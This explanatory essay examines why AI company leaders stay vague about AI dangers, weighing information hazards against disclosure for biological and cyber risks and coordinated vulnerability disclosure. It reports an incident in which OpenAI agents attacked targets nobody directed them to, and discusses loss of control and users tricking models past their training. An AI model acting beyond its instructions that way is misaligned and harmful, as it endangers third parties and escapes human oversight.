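# Why AI company leaders are vague about AI dangers: fear of helping attackers, fear of public panic, and how to tell restraint from evasion

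## What AI leaders say about catastrophic risk and what they leave out

Several leaders of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier systems, have warned publicly that the technology could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, a crippling attack on computer networks, or AI that nobody can bring back under control. These leaders sometimes give a mechanism and a time frame, but at other times they say only that AI is dangerous, without explaining how the harm would come about, what their company's own tests found, or how likely they think it is.

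Leaders may leave such things out for two kinds of reasons. Details could help an attacker, and blunt language could cause panic or fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. A leader who keeps quiet because speaking would do other people more harm than good is showing restraint. It is evasion if the motive is to avoid scrutiny, expense or embarrassment, though an evasive leader can cite the same dangers.

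The leaders discussed here are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and Elon Musk of xAI, which some recent press reports call SpaceXAI. Amodei publishes long essays under his own name, so much of the quotable material is his. Leaders also post on social media, give interviews and testify to legislatures (Amodei gave the US Senate's judiciary committee written testimony in July 2023). Their companies publish technical documents, including safety frameworks, which set out in advance how a company means to handle dangerous capabilities, and system cards, or model reports, which accompany a particular model and describe its tests and safeguards. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's system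 cards often run to hundreds of pages and aim for completeness.

Where a statement appears matters when judging what it omits. A chief executive who leaves sample sizes out of an essay may have published them in the system card, so they aren't hidden, though few readers will open the card. News coverage can also drop a speaker's qualifications. In the January essay, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that what he calls powerful AI (roughly, systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks) would arrive within one to two years, and a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news summary of the essay, made his forecast firmer by reporting a "strong belief" that the world would face it within a year or two.

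### Biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control

Biological misuse means using an AI system to help make or release a disease agent or toxin as a weapon. Amodei worries less about a model revealing secret facts than about it giving patient, step-by-step help. He thinks a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process and fix problems along the way, as technical support does with a computer, so that lack of skill would no longer stop most people who wish to do mass harm. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline, often a person who has only the internet. The baseline matters because tripling a chance of one in a million is very different from tripling a chance of one in ten.

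The evidence on biological uplift is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped guide, cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, and their results were generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, who may not have been representative. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help beyond what the internet alone provided. Laws and treaties limit direct tests of bioweapon development, so researchers often give people harmless tasks that resemble it. It is uncertain how well those results carry over, and some experts argue that novices would still have significant difficulty getting equipment and regulated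 materials and carrying out complex procedures.

Cyber misuse means using AI to break into, steal from or disable computer systems. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in their operations. They cite a developer's November 2025 report that one attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. It is harder to establish whether AI has increased the number or severity of attacks, since better detection would also raise the number recorded.

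In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That has since changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take many steps by themselves) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is the company that hosts many of the world's AI models.

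No one had directed the agents to those targets, so the incident is as relevant to loss of control as to misuse. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for a much worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about whether this will happen. Some find human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

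AI company leaders may be vague about loss of control because they don't know how it would happen, not because they fear helping attackers or causing panic. xAI calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" in a passage of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Amodei similarly argues in the January essay that we don't need a particular story of how things go wrong to see the danger in systems that are intelligent, persistent and hard to control. That seems a fair explanation of why nobody can give a detailed scenario, but it doesn't justify a company being vague about which tests it ran for warning signs, or what they found.

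### Operational detail, evidential detail and risk judgement

Suppose a bank writes to tell its customers that its branches face a risk of burglary. The letter does not include the alarm code, and no sensible customer would complain, because an honest customer has no use for it. The code is operational detail, meaning information that would help someone carry out an attack.

Now suppose the bank had hired a security firm to try to break in, and the letter leaves out how many branches the firm tried, how many it got into, and whether the alarms were on. These facts are evidential detail, meaning information that lets a reader check a claim about danger or safety. Finally, suppose the manager privately expects a burglary within the year and doubts the insurance would cover it, while the letter calls security "a priority". The manager has left out a risk judgement, which is what a speaker believes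 about how likely, severe and near a danger is, and how ready the organisation is for it. A burglar can do very little with that belief, but a customer deciding where to keep their savings would want it more than anything else in the letter.

(The line between operational and evidential detail is not perfectly clean. "The testers got into four branches out of ten" is probably fine to print. "The testers got into four branches out of ten through the same unlocked skylight" is not, at least until somebody locks the skylight.)

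In AI, operational detail would be, for example, a working method for making a pathogen, which Amodei openly declines to discuss. Evidential detail includes how many people took part in an uplift study, what the comparison group had, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. In the January essay he writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed that models might already give substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He does not say how many people the company measured or how often they succeeded without AI. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from either number, and without them a reader can't judge how much a "tripling" matters. Readers wouldn't normally expect such figures in an essay for the general public, so their absence proves little by itself.

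Amodei is more forthcoming about how he judges the risk. He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are added up over a few years and across millions of people, with casualties that could reach the millions. He gives the severity and a rough time frame, but describes the likelihood only as "serious".

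Companies' formal statements can be harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues record the explanations that several developers gave for putting extra safeguards on models released in 2025. OpenAI called its step precautionary and said that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic said that it could not rule out that further testing would show its model to have crossed the relevant threshold. These are real disclosures, and a company with nothing to hide might well choose the same words. But "we cannot rule it out" is equally true whether a company puts the chance at 2% or 60%. To tell which, a reader has to look for the underlying results, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers report biological and chemical test results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they consider them sensitive.

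### Withholding facts and softening tone

Speakers withhold a fact or judgement when they leave it out of what they tell the public, and soften it when they include it but make it sound smaller. For example, a bank that has had ten break-ins is softening if it reports "some recent security events" and withholding if it doesn't mention the break-ins.

The two fears justify different kinds of restraint. The fear of helping attackers is chiefly a reason to withhold operational detail. It does little to justify mild wording, since an attacker learns almost nothing from whether a leader says "concerned" or "frightened". The fear of panic or fatalism is mainly a reason to choose one's tone with care. Some people also use it to justify withholding facts that are alarming however they are put, but then they need evidence that the public really does react badly to such facts. Legal limits and government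 secrecy can also keep people silent. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons may risk breaking national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that governments often classify the relevant data.

In the January essay, Amodei urges people to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He is partly worried about fatalism, but most of the passage concerns politics. He thinks that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 put people off with language from religion and science fiction, and that the backlash left the issue polarised and gridlocked. Anyone assessing his reasons should distinguish this fear of backlash from fears of panic or fatalism. He was not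 asking people to keep quiet, and he describes the same essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took its intended reader to be someone who knows the basics, has not thought much about the subject, and will listen because of who is speaking. One would expect a writer with that reader in mind to soften his tone somewhat.

### The 2023 statement and the warnings of 2026

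AI company leaders have sometimes spoken plainly about catastrophic risk. On 30 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of major AI laboratories joined many scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Suleyman (then head of Inflection AI), Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

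The signatories used a very strong word, "extinction", but gave no mechanism, probability or date. A reporter in The Independent's *Mitigating ‘extinction’ from AI should be ‘global priority’, experts say* observed that they had not even made clear what might become extinct. In the terms above, they made a risk judgement about severity but none about likelihood, nearness or readiness, and they offered no evidential detail.

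Fear of helping attackers can't explain this, because a probability wouldn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. Fear of public panic doesn't fit well either, because the signatories had just endorsed a statement containing the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, gave a simpler explanation. It said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a succinct statement to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Each added claim about how or when extinction might happen would probably have led fewer people to sign.

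Each of Amodei's three 2026 essays is more direct than the last. In January he wrote that nothing in his essay was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called the evidence of AI's power and risks undeniable and wanted outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That warning includes a mechanism, a time frame and a cost, but no probability.

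Other leaders publicly agreed with Amodei within days, at a time of wide public alarm about AI. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman ("we need to pace the frontier"), Musk ("Dario is right") and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who backed independent auditors. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Hassabis as saying that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that details remained to be worked out. These competitors plainly endorsed a slower pace. But leaders can sound blunt by endorsing someone else's warning without judging the risk themselves, and in the remarks the two outlets quote, none of the four says how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

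Blunt warnings don't make a leader's motives clear either. According to The Indian Express, critics including the technology investor David Sacks quickly questioned why Amodei had written as he did, and Amodei himself acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would suit it. Both loud and quiet warnings can serve a company's interests, so an outsider learns fairly little from how alarmed a leader sounds. It is more useful to ask what kind of information is missing and whether the reason for leaving it out fits. An attacker might exploit a laboratory method, but it is much harder to see how one could use the number of participants in a study or a chief executive's estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

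## The argument for withholding details of biological misuse

A working method for making a disease agent is a clear example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the term as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition leaves out false information, though that can also hurt people.

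### Data, idea, template and attention hazards

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed, and four of his types bear on biological weapons. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create a hazard.

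A template hazard arises when people can copy a whole pattern of behaviour. Bostrom's examples are a bad role model and a firm whose way of organising itself gives it an edge that a competitor could imitate. For weapons, a full account of how an earlier group recruited staff and hid its work might serve as a template even with all the science removed.

An attention hazard is the risk that pointing out a danger will direct would-be attackers to it, even if the warning gives no method. The facts may already be public, but an attacker would have to search through countless ways to do harm to find the most effective one, and a prominent warning can save him much of that work. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

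A leader who leaves out laboratory methods therefore avoids data hazards and some idea hazards, but not the attention hazard, which the warning itself creates.

Bostrom catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm, but he does not recommend silence. He doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, and he thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard. He warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Another of his hazards is the "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions wear away the habit of telling the truth. This risk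 seems especially relevant to a chief executive, for whom "it might help terrorists" would be a convenient reason to be vague.

### What leaders withhold about biology, and what they disclose

By July 2023, Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could contribute to the misuse of biology. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a fuller private briefing. He said that some steps in causing harm with biology require specialised expertise, and that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. He was blunter at the hearing, where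 Kasperowicz (2023), in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, quotes him calling this "a grave threat to U.S. national security".

The period covered by that 2023 forecast has now ended. By January 2026, Amodei thought models were likely approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of producing a weapon. If he is right, his forecast was not far off, although he is judging it by his own company's measurements.

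The phrase "very coarse" covered two kinds of omission. Amodei left out operational detail by not telling the senators which steps the models could fill in. He also did not say how many people took part in the study or how the researchers scored the answers. These are details about the evidence, and the reason for leaving out the steps doesn't apply to them.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) explains the company's safeguards but withholds "sensitive details" that might help people get around them. The withheld details concern the safeguards rather than pathogens. OpenAI expected its coming models to reach what it calls the "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological threat. The company said that it trains models to refuse harmful requests, runs monitors that block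 suspicious answers, sends some cases to human reviewers, suspends accounts, and pays outside experts to try to defeat these safeguards. It also admitted that its capability assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, which is useful for readers to know and doesn't help an attacker.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei declines to describe methods for producing a biological weapon and says his reasons "should be obvious", but he discloses a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards. He explains that the measurements behind his "doubling or tripling" estimate led the company to release Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. In some models, they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. Anthropic added the classifiers as a second line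 of defence because, he concedes, users can trick any model into ignoring its training.

He also answers objections at length. To sceptics who said in 2023 that everything was on Google anyway, he replies that genomes are freely available but certain key steps, and a huge amount of practical know-how, are not. Others said that models could supply theory but no practical help in acquiring a weapon, and he offers the mid-2025 measurements in response. Still others would rely on safeguards outside AI, such as having DNA manufacturers check their orders. Amodei supports such checks but notes that no federal rule requires them, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. (This is a telling figure about a real weakness, and he manages to give it without naming a provider.)

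The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people who could use such help would want to. Biological attacks may infect the attacker, are hard to aim, and take months of patience. The historical record gives this objection some support. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that attributes just 0.02% of historical terrorist attacks to biological agents. Amodei calls this flimsy protection because motives change, organised terrorists can be very patient, and even if the motive is rare, one attacker who has it is enough.

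An open letter of 4 June 2026 shows how widely AI company leaders share this concern. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, signed the letter, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories ask Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check orders and customers' identities and keep records. They write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but see a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting the world from biological weapons will "meaningfully erode".

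A month later, Axios reported that when it asks AI leaders in private which risk worries them most, almost all say a killer pathogen, but that in public they express this fear only "in more careful ways". The careful version may be more accurate. Still, "a real possibility" is a vague estimate from people who apparently regard this as the worst thing their technology might do. By contrast, 272 researchers in a survey that Axios cites estimated a 12% chance that, by 2030, AI-enabled weapons and similar mass-harm capabilities would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

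### Four premises and the evidence for them

Leaders rarely spell out why biological details should stay private, and Amodei thinks that the reasons are obvious. Written out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. The detail would help someone who lacks it.
2. It adds something to what is already public.
3. Publishing it would help defenders less than it would help attackers.
4. The speaker can give the warning without it.

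If all four hold, leaving the detail out is restraint. If any of them fails, this argument doesn't justify leaving it out, though the speaker may have another good reason to.

The main worry is that published details could help people who have the will and some of the means to misuse biology but don't know enough. A state weapons programme employs its own virologists and would learn little from a chief executive's essay. A person with no patience and no access to materials couldn't do much even with good instructions.

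Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the newest models scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that having a written plan is not the same as having a weapon.

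The company also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude showed no sign of uplift. But even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which Anthropic takes as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. If so, written knowledge would matter more. A pilot with eight people doing fairly basic tasks is weak evidence for this, and Anthropic has since backed a larger study.

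The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence against this argument. The cult had ample money and equipment when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, it had obtained only a harmless strain of the kind used in vaccines. It needed the right material and better technical skill, and a few more published facts would probably not have supplied either.

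Amodei would presumably reply that the cult had no AI model to coach it. But an essay can't coach anyone either, so a technical paragraph in his own writing would be far less dangerous than an unguarded model. Still, Bostrom's well-prepared developer could work out the details from a bare idea, and a capable model might let many more people do the same. A hint that was harmless in 2011 may therefore be more useful to an attacker who has such a model. The premise looks sound for methods and for the specific steps at which novices fail, but weak for nearly everything else a leader might leave out.

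Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to settle whether a chief executive's details about biological misuse would add to what is already public. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were in the public domain, and Quiroz-Gutierrez relates a New York Times report that publicly available AI models can provide information about making and spreading biological weapons. An executive's discretion protects people less when a chatbot will provide the same information.

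Yet the internet is also full of contradictory and misleading material, as Anthropic points out, and a novice can't easily tell which parts to trust. A company that has spent months testing its models with biosecurity experts knows which public claims are right and which steps cause the most trouble. If it confirmed a fact that anyone could find, an attacker would learn that the fact is correct and important. The availability of information online is therefore a poor argument for publishing a method, though it is a better argument against treating a whole subject as secret because some facts in it are dangerous.

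Some evidence also suggests that what models add beyond the internet has changed. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own trials, in which attack plans written with AI help were not significantly different from plans written with the internet alone. The company's 2025 result was clearly different. A leader who was wrong to imply in 2023 that models added much might be right to say so now, so readers need dated test results to judge such claims.

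Working out whether attackers gain more than defenders requires arithmetic, and nobody has good figures for it. The numbers below are invented and only show how the comparison works.

Suppose the chance of a biological attack that would kill a million people is 0.10% a year. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year. If publishing some technical detail raises the chance to 0.11%, it adds 100 expected deaths a year.

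Publication might also save lives, because hospitals, vaccine makers and health agencies could prepare better if they knew what to prepare for. For publication to break even, better preparation would have to bring the expected toll back to 1,000. At a 0.11% chance of an attack, it would have to cut the deaths from an attack by about 9%, from a million to about 909,000.

The size of the attack doesn't affect this calculation. If publication raises the chance of an attack by a fraction *r*, preparation must cut the death toll by *r*/(1 + *r*) to offset that, whether the attack would kill a thousand people or a hundred million. If *r* is one tenth, the cut is about 9%. If publication doubled the chance, the death toll would have to fall by half. A leader who wants to use this argument therefore needs some idea of by what fraction disclosure would raise the chance of an attack, but doesn't need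 to know the chance itself.

Better preparation may also help against natural epidemics, which would strengthen the case for publication. If those epidemics cause an expected 4,000 deaths a year (another invented figure) and the same measures reduce them in the same proportion, a cut of about 2% is enough to make up for the extra 100 deaths. But a company can also inform defenders privately, as Amodei offered to do for senators and OpenAI proposed to do at a biodefence summit for selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations. If private briefings don't leak, publication has to cut the toll by a further 9% beyond whatever the briefings achieve.

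That is probably a high bar for a laboratory method. Amodei argues that attack has an advantage over defence in biology, because a disease agent spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment must be organised quickly for many people. An attacker could use a published method at once, whereas a health service might need years to build a response. Private briefings also have a serious weakness, because the company chooses who hears and may leave out the scientist who would have spotted the flaw or thought of the remedy. Bostrom cites an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country stronger even in narrowly military terms. For methods, though, the premise seems likely to hold in most cases.

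The result is very different for evidential detail, such as the size of a comparison group. If publishing it doesn't raise the chance of an attack, *r* is zero, and so is the cut in the toll needed to justify publication. Any benefit is then enough, such as helping a legislator tell a strong result from a weak one. Some evidence does carry a little risk, because a trial showing that AI helps novices might encourage a novice to try it. If such a result raised the chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.101%, the toll would have to fall by about 1% to compensate, which is a small but real requirement. But a company that has already announced the result, as Anthropic has, can hardly cite that risk as a reason to hide how many people took part.

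The premise with the best evidence is that **the warning works without the detail**. The June letter's signatories include makers of synthetic DNA, former defence officials, Nobel laureates and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. They agreed on what Congress should do without explaining how to make anything. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that two senators, one from each party, had introduced a bill on the subject in February, so the signatories also had a specific proposal they could support.

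Screening was an easy case, however. The signatories write that support for it "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since scientists and governments have recognised the need for decades. Even a reader who thinks that AI adds no danger could sign. Leaders who want a more burdensome measure, such as a legal power to stop the release of a model, have to persuade people that the models are dangerous. Amodei accepts this in the January essay, writing that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

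Such evidence consists of test results, which need not contain methods. In its account of its trials, Anthropic reports how long participants had, what the comparison group could use, who did the grading, and that one small study found no uplift. It also places the danger "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and discloses that its own staff disagree about how big it is. A few months later Amodei wrote of a "serious risk" of a major attack. Both statements can be true, since a small yearly chance adds up. A hypothetical 2% chance each year, for example, comes to nearly 10% over five years. But a reader would have to guess at numbers to reconcile the statements, and the argument for withholding methods gives no reason to withhold those numbers.

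### When a warning attracts attackers

The four premises concern details, but a warning can create an attention hazard without giving any. In one well-known case, this may have happened. Late in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from a man who said they had been stolen from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One contained a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote, in a passage the Combating Terrorism Center quotes from Cullison's reporting, that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. The two men started a weapons programme the following month.

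Attackers' own accounts of why they chose a weapon are rare, and this one fits Bostrom's definition almost perfectly. One possible source of the warnings is William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said, without giving a method, that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the city's people.

Al-Zawahiri's message doesn't prove that the warnings led al-Qaeda to biological weapons, though. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which would mean it was following the example of other terrorists. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that the group may have turned to biology out of frustration with a stalled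 nuclear effort. Al-Qaeda also wanted weapons of mass destruction before al-Zawahiri wrote his message, since bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. At most, the warnings helped to turn the group towards biological ones.

The attention did not get al-Qaeda very far either. The Combating Terrorism Center puts the programme's budget at $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist al-Zawahiri relied on failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001, and al-Qaeda failed to recruit other scientists. An attention hazard can prompt an attacker to start looking without giving him the ability to succeed. That is some comfort as long as the ability remains scarce, but Amodei fears that AI will make it common.

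Al-Zawahiri's message is also relevant to anyone who writes warnings, because the claim that caught his attention was that the weapons were easy to make. AI company leaders repeat a version of that claim whenever they say that AI is lowering the barrier for people without training. They may be right to do so, because legislators need to hear it. But a leader who has told the Senate, the press and several million readers that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons has already accepted the attention hazard, and it would be strange to cite that hazard later as a reason to withhold a sample size.

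Scientists faced a similar choice in 2024 over "mirror life", organisms that do not yet exist. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and in theory researchers could build an organism from the opposite-handed versions. Medicines made from such molecules might last longer in the body. But as Amodei recounts it, a mirror organism able to reproduce might be indigestible to everything that now breaks down biological material, so it could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. A group of prominent scientists published a letter warning of the danger. According to an accompanying report, it was plausible that someone could create mirror bacteria within "the next one to few decades".

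They drew public attention to a possibility that few people had heard of and that might be worse than any existing weapon. By Bostrom's definitions, they created both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Publication still looks much easier to defend than Cohen's bag of sugar. Nobody could yet make the organism, so an attacker could not act on the letter. The people most likely to create it first were well-meaning researchers looking for better medicines. These researchers could change course only if someone told them about the danger, and nobody could have listed them all for private briefings. Cohen's television audience, by contrast, could do very little about anthrax.

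Whether mirror life is possible and what it would do are substantially uncertain. The case for having published also relies on those decades of delay. Amodei suspects that an AI far more powerful than any that existed when he was writing could work out how to make the organism much sooner and help someone do it.

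## Why cyber details can be withheld for a time and then released

A flaw in a computer program can stop being dangerous within weeks, whereas a method for making a disease agent stays dangerous until people have a defence against that agent, which may take decades. The program's maintainers fix the flaw and release a new version, called a patch, and attacks that relied on the flaw no longer work on any computer with the patch. After that, the details are useful mainly to defenders. Security teams can check whether anyone broke in before the patch, and other programmers can look for the same mistake in their own code.

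So whoever finds a software flaw can usually publish the details eventually, and mainly has to decide when. Suppose a million computers run a faulty program and, once a patch comes out, half of those still unprotected install it every 15 days (these figures are invented). If the finder publishes the details on the day of the patch, attackers can use them against a million computers. After 45 days, only 125,000 are still unprotected. Waiting another 45 days would reduce that to about 16,000, but this would protect far fewer computers than the first delay and keep the details from defenders for just as long. The patch also weakens the secrecy, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what changed.

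### From private report to publication

The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them a deadline for releasing a patch, and publishes the details afterwards.

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows how private reporting works. Anthropic recounts that after Claude found a flaw, one researcher confirmed it on a separate machine running the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues checked it again. They then sent Firefox's maker, Mozilla, a report with a description and a proposed patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that made Firefox crash. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each item first.

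Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a 90-day disclosure deadline, which the company calls the industry standard. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target drops to seven days. If the maintainers don't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes at the deadline even if they still haven't answered.

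Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack in progress, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install. This gives maintainers a reason to patch quickly, because a flaw they patch on day 80 would stay partly secret until day 125, while one they ignore would become public on day 90.

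The policy is not entirely clear, though. Anthropic also writes that it aims to share details "publicly with defenders" after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. The security firm VulnCheck cites this sentence in arguing that the policy contradicts itself. Perhaps Anthropic means to publish an outline first and the full details 45 days later, but it doesn't say so.

### The dispute between secrecy and full disclosure

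Security researchers have long disagreed about whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it before a patch exists. The best argument for secrecy is that far more people can exploit a published flaw than could have found it themselves. A criminal can use it the same day, while most users can do little to protect themselves until there is a patch.

Supporters of full disclosure, who would publish at once, reply that a company has little reason to hurry when only it and the finder know about a flaw. Its customers suffer much of the harm from a break-in, but they can't demand a patch or switch off the faulty feature if they don't know about the flaw. Secrecy also helps only until attackers find the flaw themselves, and nobody can be sure they haven't.

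A deadline is a compromise that gives the maker time to work on a fix but doesn't let it wait forever. Deadlines haven't ended disputes over disclosure. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 when Google applied its 90-day rule rigidly and disclosed a flaw.

AI makes it harder to choose the right deadline. Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance each week that some attacker independently finds a given flaw. The chance that this happens within 13 weeks, or roughly 90 days, is about 12%. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 5%, the 13-week chance rises to about 49%, which is a reason for shorter deadlines. But finders with the same tools can send maintainers more reports than they can handle, which is a reason for longer deadlines.

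### The flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

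Anthropic was withholding both the flaws and the model that had found them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link these into a complete chain. Patching the flaws doesn't remove that ability.

Anthropic's *Securing critical software for the AI era* described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others, the company published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that commits it to the details without revealing them, and promised the specifics once a fix was in place. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post. Outsiders could therefore check the company's very large claim against only a small sample.

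Anthropic has since opened a public dashboard that tracks flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
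| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

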